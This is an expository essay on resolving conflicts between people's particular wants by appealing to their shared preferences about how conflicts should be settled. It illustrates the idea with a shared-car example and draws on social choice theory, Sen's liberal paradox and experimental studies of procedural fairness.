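# Local versus Global Preferences: Settling Conflicts Between People by How They Want Conflicts Settled

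## The proposal and the distinction it rests on

A conflict of wants arises when two people want things that cannot both happen. A *local preference* is what a person wants in a particular case, such as having the shared car this Saturday. Each person may also have a *global preference*, which is a preference about how people should settle conflicts of wants across cases, whichever side that person is on. Someone might prefer taking turns, giving priority to the greater need, voting, tossing a coin, or having one side give way. A *settlement rule* is any procedure or norm that turns a conflict into an outcome, and its *verdict* is the outcome it gives in a particular case.

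The proposal is to settle conflicts between people's local preferences by appeal to their global ones. No outsider has to judge whose want is better or more important, because the people in the conflict supply the standard themselves. If they share a standard, the person who loses still endorses the rule used to settle the conflict.

Constitutional economics, which studies how people choose rules, starts from a closely related idea. Vanberg (2006), in *Democracy, Citizen Sovereignty and Constitutional Economics*, argues that nobody can tell whether a political outcome benefits a group by inspecting the outcome alone. On his view, the test is whether the members voluntarily agreed to the outcome or, failing that, to the decision rule that produced it. Agreement on the rule can therefore stand in for agreement on the result, as the proposal requires.

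### A car and two drivers

Ana and Ben share a car and both want it on Saturday. On a scale common to both of them, having the car is worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben, and going without is worth 0 to either. Ben booked first. Ana had the car last Saturday. Four familiar rules give these results:

| Settlement rule | What decides | Verdict | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater stake | Who would gain more from the car | Ana gets it | 10 | 0 |
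| Booking order | Who asked first | Ben gets it | 0 | 6 |
| Turns | Who had it last time | Ben gets it | 0 | 6 |
| Coin toss | Chance | An even chance each | 5 on average | 3 on average |

The common scale is convenient but contestable, since economists have long struggled to compare one person's gains with another's. Only the greater-stake rule depends on it. Ana and Ben could apply the other three rules without knowing how badly either of them wants the car.

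The proposal, as a procedure, has three steps:

1. Establish what each person wants, and that they cannot both have it.
2. Ask each person how people should settle clashes of this sort (and not who should get the car).
3. Apply the rule that they name to the facts, and carry out the verdict.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both answer "turns". Ana had the car last Saturday, so Ben gets it now, and Ana loses. Giving Ben the car yields 6 on the common scale, while giving it to Ana would have yielded 10, so someone who wanted to maximise total welfare would call this a mistake. Vanberg objects to this sort of reasoning in welfare economics because it is hard to say whom the advice is for. Citizens want to know how to improve their own position together with that of others, and have little use for a higher total that may leave them worse off. The total would be 4 points higher if Ben stayed at home,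 but that gives him no obvious reason to hand over the keys. Ana does have a reason to hand them over if turns is her own rule, and this is probably the main attraction of the proposal.

The procedure doesn't require Ana to stop wanting the car, or to decide that Ben's having it is the better outcome. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1952 against Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory of collective choice. According to Saito's *Arrow's Social Ordering as Moral Obligation*, Little held that a decision process arbitrates between people's value judgments and that its result is not another value judgment, so people can accept it simply as the result. Arrow later granted the distinction, but maintained that a social decision process was still a proper way to explain what "social welfare" means. Little's distinction is enough to let Ana think that the car would have done more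 good with her and still regard the matter as closed.

Now suppose Ana endorses the greater-stake rule, which gives her the car, and Ben endorses the turns rule, which gives it to him, so they disagree about the rule as well as the car. Critics charge that the conflict has merely moved to the choice of rule.

People who endorse different rules do not always reach this impasse. If Ana endorses taking turns and Ben endorses booking order, both rules give the car to Ben this Saturday, so they have no conflict to settle. But a conflict may arise next week. If Ben books first again, booking order gives him the car, while taking turns gives it to Ana.

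The phrase "clashes of this sort" in the procedure also leaves open which sort a given clash belongs to. Ana might want clashes over outings settled by taking turns, and clashes over hospital appointments settled by who has the greater need. Two people can share that scheme and still disagree about whether a visit to an ailing uncle is an outing. A global preference covers a range of cases, so the parties have to agree on how to classify the present case, or at least on a description of it that leads to one verdict.

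### What has to be true for it to work

The procedure gives an answer worth having only under certain conditions:

- The preferences exist. Ana and Ben each have some view about how people should settle such clashes, which they did not make up on the spot to satisfy the person asking.
- The preferences agree closely enough to give one verdict. As the case of turns and booking order shows, this is less than agreement on a single rule.
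- The preferences are more than the original wants restated. If Ben says "turns" only because turns gets him the car, his answer adds nothing to what he said when he asked for the car.

The first two are largely factual questions about what people think and how much they agree. The requirement that a preference be more than a restated want is harder to check because it concerns people's reasons, and Ben would say the same thing whatever his reasons were.

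Having a preference is also different from agreeing to something. Vanberg speaks of voluntary agreement, by which people commit themselves to a rule. Ana may prefer taking turns in general without ever having promised Ben anything. Vanberg complains that welfare economists treat a person as a set of preferences to be converted into numbers, and so overlook the person as someone who chooses. A third party who worked out Ana's and Ben's global preferences and imposed the result without asking them to accept it would be open to much the same complaint. The proposal is easier to defend when the people in the conflict answer the question and apply the rule themselves.

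### Liking a rule for its results

A person has a *derived preference* over rules when they favor a rule only because of the outcomes they expect it to bring them. They have an *independent preference* over rules when they favor a rule for its own qualities, such as equal treatment, even when it goes against their local preference.

Some arithmetic shows what happens if Ana and Ben have only derived preferences and think only of this Saturday. Let *p* be the probability that a rule gives the car to Ana. Then:

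- the rule is worth 10 × *p* to Ana;
- the rule is worth 6 × (1 − *p*) to Ben.

Every increase in *p* is good for Ana and bad for Ben. Ana therefore ranks greater stake first (*p* = 1), the coin toss second (*p* = ½), and turns and booking order joint last (*p* = 0). Ben's ranking is the reverse. The same would be true for any numbers, as long as both want the car and only one can have it. Asking such people about rules therefore reproduces their disagreement over the car.

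Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) give some reason to expect answers of this kind. Writing about how people choose procedures for resolving disputes, they point out that someone who states a preference in advance has to predict how both sides will behave. They connect this with a "myth of self-interest", which leads people to think that material gains and losses are what they value. They therefore expect people to prefer procedures that seem likely to give them what they want. A closely related prediction is that people will pick the procedures that give them the most control over the outcome. These predictions do not by themselves establish how people choose, but they do point to a real weakness in asking people for their rule, since a person who has just described what he wants is well placed to work out which rule would deliver it.

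One way to test Ben's preference is to suppose that he had the car last Saturday and everything else is the same, so taking turns would now give the car to Ana. If Ben would still endorse taking turns, his preference is at least partly independent of who gets the car this Saturday. If he would switch to booking order, it probably isn't. Ana's endorsement in the original case is better evidence of an independent preference, because she endorses taking turns even though it means she doesn't get the car. It isn't conclusive, since she may want the car next Saturday.

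A derived preference can still be more than a restatement of the original want. If Ana likes turns because she expects to do reasonably well from them over a year of Saturdays, her reason is self-interested, but it goes beyond wanting the car this week. Ben might have the same reason. Constitutional economics depends heavily on long-term preferences like this. In Vanberg's account, people submit to common rules because joint commitment can bring them benefits they could not otherwise have. The proposal therefore doesn't have to exclude all self-interested preferences, only preferences over rules that people derive from the case in dispute, already knowing which side they are on.

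Derived preferences also contain a forecast, which can be wrong. Vanberg and Buchanan (1989), in *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, divide preferences into an interest component, which is what people want to get, and a theory component, which is what they believe about how rules work. Ana might favour greater stake because she assumes that she will usually have more to gain. If a few months of records showed that Ben's stakes were usually higher, she might well change her mind about the rule while still wanting the same things. Vanberg and Buchanan associate politics as a contract mainly with interests, and politics as a dialogue mainly with theories. Some of Ana and Ben's disagreement over rules may therefore be about facts, and they could reduce it by talking or by looking at the calendar.

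Economists had earlier discussed the difference between valuing a rule for itself and valuing it for its effects. Arrow's theorem, from his 1951 book, shows that no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking while also meeting a short list of conditions that look desirable in a democracy. A consistent ranking must be transitive, so if society ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, it must also rank *x* above *z*. According to Saito, Abram Bergson found it unclear whether Arrow valued a decision rule in itself or for its consequences, and argued that the answer affects what counts as a fault. Someone who cares about the rule itself may find it intolerable that the group picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, while someone who cares about consequences may not mind. A minority that fears exploitation by the majority could even welcome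 the cycle, since it would mean that the same people do not lose every time.

Two people can therefore endorse the same rule and want different things from it. If Ben likes taking turns because it treats them both equally, and Ana likes it because it guarantees her a car every other week, they will agree for as long as the rule runs smoothly. They may disagree when Ben is abroad for a month and asks whether his missed Saturdays carry over.

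### Other uses of "local" and "global"

Several writers use these or similar terms differently. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls a preference global if it is about one's whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. In research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act on human values, a global meta-preference is a person's view about the whole process of combining their own values. In work on bargaining between the parts of a single agent, a preference is local if it concerns only the world the agent is actually in, not other worlds it might have been in. None of these is a preference about how two people should settle a conflict between them.

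Parfit's reason for giving global preferences priority is still useful. He imagines someone who becomes addicted to a harmless drug in unlimited supply. The addict has a very strong desire for an injection every morning and always satisfies it. If we judge a life by adding up its satisfied desires, this one is excellent, yet most people would prefer never to become addicted. Parfit sides with that preference and ignores the morning desires because the person has already considered them in forming it. Similarly, one could say that Ana, in endorsing turns, has already allowed for the Saturdays she will lose. The argument is weaker for her than for the addict because she may never have pictured a Saturday as important as this one, and because her preference also settles what Ben gets, whereas the addict's concerns a single life.

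Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, are more cautious and warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. A meta-preference is a person's preference about which of their own conflicting preferences should win, and what they should give up for it. The warning seems to apply to conflicts between people too. Ana may want the car very much and care only a little about taking turns. Her preference for turns is more general, but that does not show that it should prevail.

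## How a preference about settlement can enter a decision

Ana strongly wants the car but mildly prefers that she and Ben take turns. Whether her want for the car prevails depends on how her preference for turns enters the decision. She could weigh it against that want, along with other considerations. She could use it to decide which of her wants to press. Or she and Ben could treat it as a vote for a rule, then apply the rule without reconsidering how much either wants the car.

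### As one more term in a person's utility

Economists usually represent what a person wants with a utility function, which gives a higher number to outcomes the person likes better. A simple way to bring in a concern for fairness is to add a term for it. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, added terms for the dislike of unequal shares. They wanted to explain why people share in some experiments and act as if wholly selfish in others. For two people their formula is:

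*U* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here *x* is the person's own payoff and *y* is the other person's. The weight *α* measures how much the person minds being behind, and *β* how much they mind being ahead. Other economists often call these weights envy and guilt. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is no larger than *α* and always below 1, because someone with a guilt weight of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead.

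Suppose one person, the divider, has 10 units to share with someone who has no say. Each unit he keeps beyond an equal split adds 1 to his payoff. It also widens the gap between them by 2, and his guilt over that subtracts 2*β*. He is therefore better off keeping the unit only if *β* is below 0.5.

| Divider keeps | Other person gets | Utility if *β* = 0.6 | Utility if *β* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
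| 10 | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 − 2.4 = 4.6 | 7 − 1.6 = 5.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The divider prefers an equal split if his guilt weight is 0.6 and keeps everything if it is 0.4. He never gives away more than half, because he would then have less money than under an equal split and less than the other person.

In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20 percent of dividers gave nothing, 20 percent gave half, and the other 60 percent gave something in between, which the formula doesn't allow. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data refute this prediction, and they suggest letting guilt grow faster as the gap widens. If guilt were 0.05 times the square of the gap, for example, the divider would do best to keep 7.5 units and give 2.5.

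*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles. The average weight on guilt is 0.331, with a 95 percent interval from 0.266 to 0.396. A divider with that weight would keep all 10 units. But individuals differed widely, so the average is a poor guide to how many people would share.

A dislike of unequal shares is not quite a global preference, because a global preference would cover strangers too and treat both sides equally. Fehr and Schmidt describe the dislike as self-centred, meaning that the person compares his own payoff with other people's and doesn't mind inequality among the others. He may also object more to a gap when he is the one with less. Fehr and Schmidt assume that he does, but in the studies that estimated the weights people put on having less and on having more, Nunnari and Pozzi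 found the expected asymmetry only about 40 percent of the time.

The formula also isn't much help to Ana and Ben, because they can't divide the car. With their stakes in the formula, Ana is ahead by 10 if she gets the car, and even a guilt weight of 0.6 leaves her with 4. If Ben gets it, she has nothing and may also envy him. So she wants the car as long as her guilt weight is below 1.

A term for the rule itself works better. Let *t* be what Ana would lose, on the same scale, by taking the car when it isn't her turn. Taking it is worth 10 − *t* to her, and leaving it to Ben is worth 0. If *t* is 12, she hands over the keys willingly. If *t* is 4, she still prefers to take the car, though she enjoys it less. She will break the rule whenever the car is worth more to her than *t*, and the same is true if a computer program makes the calculation for her.

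### Dworkin's objection, and a reply

If a person's utility includes preferences about other people's shares, anyone who adds up utilities to reach a decision will count those preferences. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what others get. He argued that if we count external preferences, we count some people twice, because other people's goodwill or ill will toward a person counts for or against him in addition to his own claim.

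Suppose Ben's friend Carl will never use the car but would love Ben to have it, with a strength of 5 on the common scale. Ana's 10 would beat Ben's 6, but Carl's 5 raises the total for Ben to 11, so Ben gets the car. Carl's fondness for Ben seems a poor reason to give Ana for losing.

H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that this is not double counting. Ben's preference and Carl's preference are each counted once, and if we left Carl's out, we would be counting Carl less than everyone else. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, so Dworkin's remaining objection is to the content of such preferences. Ana's share now depends on how people feel about her and Ben, and in the cases that concerned Dworkin most, those feelings were prejudices.

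This worry often does not apply to global preferences. If Carl says "turns" instead of "Ben", his preference supports Ben this Saturday and Ana the next. It names nobody, and he would have to hold it even if his friend were on the losing side. But a general rule can still favour a particular person. Carl could favour a rule that gives priority to whoever has lived in the town longest, knowing who that is.

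Refusing to count any preference about what other people get would be too crude a way to avoid the problem, because it would exclude Ana's concern for fair turns along with Carl's favouritism. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls such preferences nosy, and its examples include both a wish that other people receive equitable treatment and a wish to protect them from their own choices.

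### As a filter on which preferences count

Ana could also apply a filter herself by deciding which of her preferences she wants others to take into account. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen came to this idea through a paradox he had published a few years earlier.

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from matters that a society should leave to the individual, such as the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back, even if most of your neighbours have views about it. His best-known example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of a racy book. Prude would like nobody to read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy even more the thought of Prude having to. Their rankings are:

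| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains Prude's seemingly odd middle choice by saying that he thinks the book will do less harm in his own hands than in Lewd's.

Now give each of them a small personal right, and add a condition that few people would reject:

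- **Prude's right.** Between Prude reading the book and no one reading it, Prude decides. He prefers that no one read it.
- **Lewd's right.** Between Lewd reading the book and no one reading it, Lewd decides. He prefers to read it.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too. (Economists call this the Pareto principle.) Both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it.

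The two rights and unanimity together produce a cycle. By Prude's right, it is better that no one reads the book than that Prude reads it. By Lewd's right, it is better that Lewd reads it than that no one does. By unanimity, it is better that Prude reads it than that Lewd does. So whatever the society chooses, another option is better by one of its own principles. Sen's theorem generalises the example by showing that no method that works for every possible set of rankings can respect unanimity and also give at least two people a right of this kind.

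The cycle resembles one that Condorcet found in majority voting in the eighteenth century. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, if three equal groups rank three options in rotated orders, each option loses to another by two to one. In Prude and Lewd's case, neither can outvote the other, and the cycle arises because each has preferences about what the other does.

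Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book. Both prefer this to Lewd reading it, and the deal would satisfy Vanberg's test of voluntary agreement. But Prude would then read a book he would rather leave alone, while Lewd would go without a book he wants to read. They both prefer the deal only because Prude wants to keep the book from Lewd and Lewd wants to see Prude read it.

#### Sen's way out

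In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), Sen pointed out that people can have preferences about how others should treat their preferences. Lewd might want Prude to read the book but not want that preference to count, because he believes Prude's reading is Prude's own business. In *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) describe the "liberal individual" on whom the solution depends as a person who asks others to count only the preferences that are compatible with what other people prefer in their own protected spheres.

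One such person can be enough. According to Craven (1982), in *Liberalism and Individual Preferences*, this result comes from Suzumura, in *On the Consistency of Libertarian Claims*, who developed Sen's idea. Spelled out, the solution needs three things:

1. Unanimity applies only to preferences that people want to count.
2. At least one person limits the preferences he wants to count to those that fit into a single consistent ranking along with every preference that people hold within their own rights.
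3. The rights by themselves don't produce a cycle.

This works because the consistent ranking described in the second condition agrees with everyone's exercise of their rights and contains every preference that the liberal individual wants to count. It therefore contains every preference that is still unanimous, since no preference is unanimous without him. The society can adopt this ranking, which has no cycles because it is consistent.

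In the example, Lewd's right makes Lewd reading better than no one reading, and Prude's right makes no one reading better than Prude reading. The only consistent ranking that respects both rights puts Lewd reading first, no one reading second and Prude reading last. Lewd's preferences for Prude reading don't fit this ranking, so he sets them aside and asks others to count only his preference for reading the book himself over no one reading it. Prude still prefers reading the book himself to Lewd reading it, but only he now asks for that preference to count. Unanimity therefore no longer applies, which breaks the cycle, and Lewd reads the book.

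Prude could achieve the same result by setting aside his preferences about Lewd's reading. A third person could too, as Craven notes, if that person also preferred Prude to read the book and declined to have the preference counted. In each case Lewd reads the book, although both he and Prude would have preferred Prude to read it. Someone who cares mainly about satisfying preferences will see this as a loss, and Lewd's only answer is that he chose not to press that preference.

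The third condition rules out cases like one the philosopher Allan Gibbard published in 1974. Two people each have the right to choose what they wear. One wants to match the other, who wants to be different. Whatever they wear, one of them has a right and a reason to change. The conflict doesn't depend on a unanimous preference, so setting one aside wouldn't help.

#### What the filter leaves open

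Under Sen's solution, Lewd can still care as much as he likes about Prude's reading habits, provided he doesn't want that preference to influence the decision. Asking people to stop caring what others do would be hopeless, according to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, which points out that many social problems exist because some people want to do things that others think bad. The solution needs only one person who is willing to leave such a preference out of the decision, but people who feel strongly about other people's conduct often think their preferences should count.

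Craven proposes a larger change, in which Lewd adopts Prude's preference about Prude's reading as his own. Liberalism then becomes part of what people want, and nobody needs a separate right. This makes some conflicts rarer. Craven calculates that with three people, three options and every combination of strict rankings equally likely, the chance of having no majority winner is 1 in 18. If one person adopts a second person's preference about one pair of options, and the second adopts the third's preference about another pair, the chance falls to 1 in 27.

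But if Lewd has really come to prefer that Prude not read the book, he no longer has the local preference that caused the trouble, so his global preference has nothing to overrule. Sen's version seems closer to ordinary experience, in which people can hold back a wish while still having it. Craven also shows that people cannot always adopt each other's preferences. If one person always agrees with a second about some pair of options, and the second always takes the opposite view from the first, no pair of rankings can satisfy both conditions.

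Filters of this sort also depend on knowing whose business something is. Gotoh and colleagues compare the colour of a shirt with smoking in a shared space. It seems natural to let each person choose a shirt, but someone has to decide whether the smoker has a right to smoke or the non-smoker has a right to clean air, and the idea of a personal sphere doesn't settle that. It doesn't settle who gets the car either, because Ana and Ben each have a want about their own Saturday and neither is being nosy. To filter her preferences, Ana would need a principle such as "my want shouldn't count when it isn't my turn", and she would have to know the rule for turns before she could apply it.

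Sugden, in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, argues that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty, and he lists Robert Nozick among its earlier critics. For Nozick, a right lets a person fix some feature of the world, and society then chooses among the possibilities that remain. On this view, Prude is free to put the book down, but his right gives him no say over how society ranks the outcomes. This may well be a better account of rights, but it doesn't remove every conflict with unanimity. Gotoh and colleagues report that other economists have derived several versions of Sen's impossibility from rights understood as freedom of action.

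### As a choice of rule

The three-step procedure for Ana and Ben uses global preferences in a third way, to choose a rule that alone determines the outcome. Under turn-taking, Ben would get the car even if the strength of Ana's want rose to 20. If breaking the rule instead carried a penalty of 12, Ana would get the car after that increase.

Craven describes something similar in a person who is liberal towards someone else. This person may put his liberalism strictly ahead of everything else, following the other's preference whenever the other has one and consulting his own opinion only when the other is indifferent. Economists call this lexicographic priority, after the way dictionaries order words by first letter, then by second. Craven notes the practical advantage that nobody has to measure how strongly anyone feels. For Ana and Ben, the rule comes first in this sense. Their wants might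 matter again if the rule didn't settle the matter, for instance if the car were new and nobody had had a turn.

The usual mathematics of social choice makes it hard to express an independent preference over rules. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, an aggregation rule (a rule that combines people's votes or preferences) is a list that pairs each possible set of inputs with a decision. Two procedures that always lead to the same decisions therefore count as the same rule. But people may care about differences that the list leaves out. Ana might be happy to follow a calendar but resent a landlord who assigns the car each week, even if the landlord always assigns it in turn.

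Gotoh and colleagues get round this by having people rank pairs, each made up of an outcome and the mechanism that brings it about. In their own example, Ann marries Edwin and the Judge stays single, either after she has refused the Judge's proposal or without his ever having proposed. They count these as different states because the same outcome came about in different ways. In the smoking example, one could likewise prefer clean air that the smoker freely grants to clean air that the non-smoker has the right to demand.

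They then have the society choose its rights before anyone applies them, and require the chosen rights to work for whatever preferences people have later. Suppose that a society gives the non-smoker a right to clean air because most people dislike smoke at the time. If the right lapsed whenever a smoker wanted a cigarette badly enough, it would fail this requirement, and the two would again have to argue about how much each of them wanted to win. Ana and Ben's rule of taking turns has to meet the same requirement, because it would not serve its purpose if they reconsidered it every Saturday based on who wanted what.

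### Why the rule should outrank the want

Once Ana has said "turns", her desire for the car no longer affects who gets it. Why should one of her preferences determine whether another counts?

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) suggests an answer based on people's desires about their own desires. Frankfurt imagines an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. In Frankfurt's view, the addict identifies with his wish to resist, so he acts against his own will when he gives in. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen criticised economists for using a single ranking to describe a person's interests, choices and welfare. He made the related proposal that a person could have several rankings and also rank those rankings. Ana might have one ranking that always puts her own use of the car first and another that puts whoever's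 turn it is first, and think it better to act on the second.

Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If we ask why the addict's craving shouldn't win, pointing to another desire about the craving doesn't help, because we can also ask why that desire should win. Watson thought that authority comes from a person's values, meaning what the person judges worth pursuing, which may differ from what he wants most.

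This helps Ana only a little. Her preference has some claim to be more than a liking if she thinks turns are fair, but not if she merely enjoys an orderly calendar. But if she wants the car to visit a sick uncle, and judges that the visit matters more than a tidy rota, Watson's distinction gives her local want some authority too. Besides, Frankfurt and Watson write about conflicts within one person, as Parfit did with his addict, so their accounts can't be enough to settle what Ana owes Ben.

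A better reply is that Ana can't easily complain about a verdict that follows from a rule she would hold other people to. Suppose she loses the car and says the result is unfair. Ben can fairly answer that she endorses turns for everyone, including him, and that she would have relied on the same rule if he had been the one to have the car last week. This reply requires only that she endorse the rule for both of them, not that her preference for turns be stronger or deeper than her desire for the car.

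But endorsements vary a great deal in strength. Craven imagines someone who prefers yellow socks to green, but who would lose two teeth in a fight to protect a society in which his neighbour can wear whichever colour he likes. It would be strange if this person complained when his neighbour chose green, because he has told everyone that he would accept a much greater loss to protect the rule.

At the other extreme, suppose Ana likes taking turns only slightly, so that breaking the rule lowers her utility by 4. This Saturday is her father's funeral, she has no other transport, and the car is worth 100 to her. It is still worth 6 to Ben, and it is his turn. If her liking for turns is one term in her utility, taking the car gives her 96 and leaving it to Ben gives her 0, so she prefers to take it. If the turn-taking rule alone determines who gets the car, Ben drives it to the beach.

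Ana may protest that she never meant turns to cover funerals. This is a fair protest if she would have let Ben have the car for his father's funeral, because then the rule she endorses for both of them has an exception for funerals. If Ben accepts the same exception, the rule gives her the car. But if she would have insisted on her turn while Ben missed the funeral, she has little to complain about. Even then, a friend of both could reasonably say that Ben should hand over the keys. Ana's endorsement limits what she can demand from Ben, but missing the funeral would still be a serious loss for her.

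Ana may instead think that anyone, including Ben, should be free to break the rule when following it would be more than a minor burden. In that case she isn't being inconsistent, because she supports taking turns as one consideration with modest weight. Applying it as a strict rule would give her preference more authority than she gave it. Ben might have a stronger case if she had promised to follow the rota.

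Even if Ana and Ben both say they want to settle clashes over the car by taking turns, they should also ask each other how much they would be prepared to lose before wanting an exception, and whether they would allow the other person an exception on the same terms.

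## Whether people have preferences about how conflicts are settled

When someone asked Ana and Ben how to settle clashes over the car, both had an answer ready. Many people have probably never thought about it, and an answer given on request may only reveal who they expect to win under each rule. It would be better evidence of an independent preference if someone accepted or paid for a rule that they expected to leave them worse off, or if they judged the same outcome differently depending on how it came about. Ana, for example, might accept losing the car in a fair draw but not losing it because Ben pocketed the keys.

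Neither would quite establish a global preference, which has to hold whichever side the person is on. *Purely procedural preferences* (Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen, 2019) cites experiments in which people valued keeping control of a decision for its own sake. Such a person has a real preference about procedure, but may not want the other person to have control next time.

### The same outcome, reached differently

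The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began the modern study of these reactions with *Procedural Justice* (1975). In their mock trials, people, including those who lost, thought a hearing was fairer when each side presented its own case than when an investigator for the court gathered the evidence. Thibaut and Walker attributed this largely to the control it gave each side. But if people want to present their own case only because it improves their chances of winning, the preference is derived.

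Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested that explanation in 1990 by giving students a task with a work target. Some students gave their views before the experimenter set the target, some gave them afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and the rest had no chance to speak. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than those who never spoke, a difference that control over the target can't explain.

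In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) studied lotteries using a game in which two people want different outcomes but would both rather agree than get nothing. Players accepted and rejected a fair lottery in much the same pattern as an even division. In a second game, where chance picked the offer, players accepted an unequal outcome more readily from a fair draw than from a biased one.

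Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2012), in *Everyone Wants a Chance*, found the same kind of reaction in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. The proposer usually has the better role, so Grimalda and colleagues varied how equal the players' chances of getting it were. People accepted a given offer less often as the chances became more unequal. Since rejecting an offer meant giving up money, these players were paying to object to how the roles had been assigned.

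Chlaß and colleagues point out that a loaded draw also changes what people can expect to receive, so people in the lottery experiments may have been objecting to that rather than to the procedure itself. If a fair coin gives Ana 5 on average and a loaded one gives her 3, she may resent the loaded coin only because she expects 2 less. The organisational researchers Russell Cropanzano and Maureen Ambrose concluded in 2001 that people's judgments of fair procedures and of fair shares both derive, in some sense, from what they expect to get. On that view, the lottery experiments show that people care about their prospects as well as their winnings, but not that they have preferences about procedures that aren't derived from what they expect to get.

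### Paying for a procedure that changes nothing

To get round this problem, Chlaß and colleagues looked for people who expected the same outcome from two procedures and asked whether they still preferred one. Their 352 students at the University of Jena worked in pairs with €6 to divide. A proposer could offer an equal split, or could keep 60 cents and give the other person €5.40. The other person, the responder, had different powers in each of three games:

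- **Dictator game.** The responder can say whether she agrees, but the proposal goes ahead anyway.
- **Yes-no game.** The responder accepts or rejects without seeing the proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing.
- **Ultimatum game.** The responder sees the proposal and then accepts or rejects it, with the same result if she rejects.

Each student played the ultimatum game and one of the others, choosing what to do in both roles. They then learned which role they had, and could offer 15 cents to guarantee their preferred game instead of leaving it to an even chance. They also guessed how four people in the other role would behave, and earned €3 for a correct guess.

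Of the students, 140 made the same choices in both games and expected others to do so too, so the choice of game should have made no difference to how much money they got. Even so, 83 of them (59 percent) preferred one of the games, and 30 (21 percent) were willing to pay for it.

| Games compared | Students | Preferred the other game to the ultimatum game | Would pay for it | Preferred the ultimatum game | Would pay for it |
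|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator and ultimatum | 60 | 35 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Yes-no and ultimatum | 80 | 27 | 11 | 17 | 2 |

Chlaß and colleagues also gave the students a test of moral reasoning. Students who relied more on equal rights in that test were more likely to state a preference between the yes-no and ultimatum games, each of which arguably treats the players equally. In the yes-no game, neither player knows more than the other when deciding, and in the ultimatum game, the responder knows the offer before accepting or rejecting it. Students who chose the dictator game tended to mention efficiency.

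The guesses were a rather coarse check on what people expected. A proposer who offers an equal split and thinks each responder has a 15 percent chance of rejecting it will still guess that all four will accept. But a rejection would cost her €3, so replacing an even chance of the dictator game with certainty is worth about 22 cents to her, which is more than the fee. Some of the proposers who paid for the dictator game may therefore have done so only to avoid the risk of rejection. This explains the responders less well, since five of the 25 were willing to pay for the dictator game even though it took away their own veto.

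Another result is a bigger problem for anyone looking for global preferences. The ultimatum game gives the responder an informed veto, and 13 of 38 responders preferred it to the yes-no game, compared with 4 of 42 proposers. None of the 13 would pay for it. The students knew both roles from having made decisions in each, but many seem to have favoured the procedure that suited the role they ended up with. Their preference was independent of the outcome, since they expected no extra money from it, but not of which side they were on.

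### Choosing a rule with the stakes in view

Ana and Ben have to choose a rule when each already knows what they stand to lose. Engelmann and Grüner (2017) put people in that position in *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*. Groups of five chose between option B, which paid everyone nothing extra, and option A, which gave each person a private gain or loss of up to €7. Each member first proposed how many votes A should need, from one to five. The computer picked one member's proposal, and the group then voted under that rule.

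A selfish person who gains from A would propose that one vote is enough to adopt it, then cast that vote herself. One who loses from A would propose requiring all five votes, then vote against it. Many of the 45 participants proposed less selfish thresholds, usually closer to majority rule, but only 4.3 percent of votes went against the voter's own payoff.

How much these people gave up by proposing majority rule depended on their stakes. Suppose the others vote selfishly and are equally likely to be for or against A. A person who gains from A can get it for certain by proposing that one vote is enough, but under majority rule she gets it about 69 percent of the time. Proposing majority rule therefore costs her about 3 cents on average when 10 cents are at stake, and about €2.19 when €7 is at stake. Engelmann and Grüner found that a sizable share of people adjusted their proposals gradually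 to their stakes. This suggests that these people weigh the rule against the money, as Ana weighs her penalty *t* for breaking the rule against the value of the car, rather than putting the rule before every want.

In a second treatment, with 55 people, each person had a 20 percent chance of gaining €14 if A passed and would otherwise lose €1. One winner's gain outweighs four losses, so the group does best if a single vote is enough to pass A. Under that rule the expected payoff is €2.33 per person, compared with 48 cents under majority rule with selfish voters. Someone who already knows that she would lose €1 could block A by proposing unanimity. Proposing that one vote is enough would cost her 59 cents on average, because there is a 59 percent chance that at least one of the other four is a winner. A substantial share of voters were willing to protect the minority in this way, at least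 to some degree. But groups that chose their own rule did only slightly better than groups that had to use majority rule, and earned well below what the best rule could have given them.

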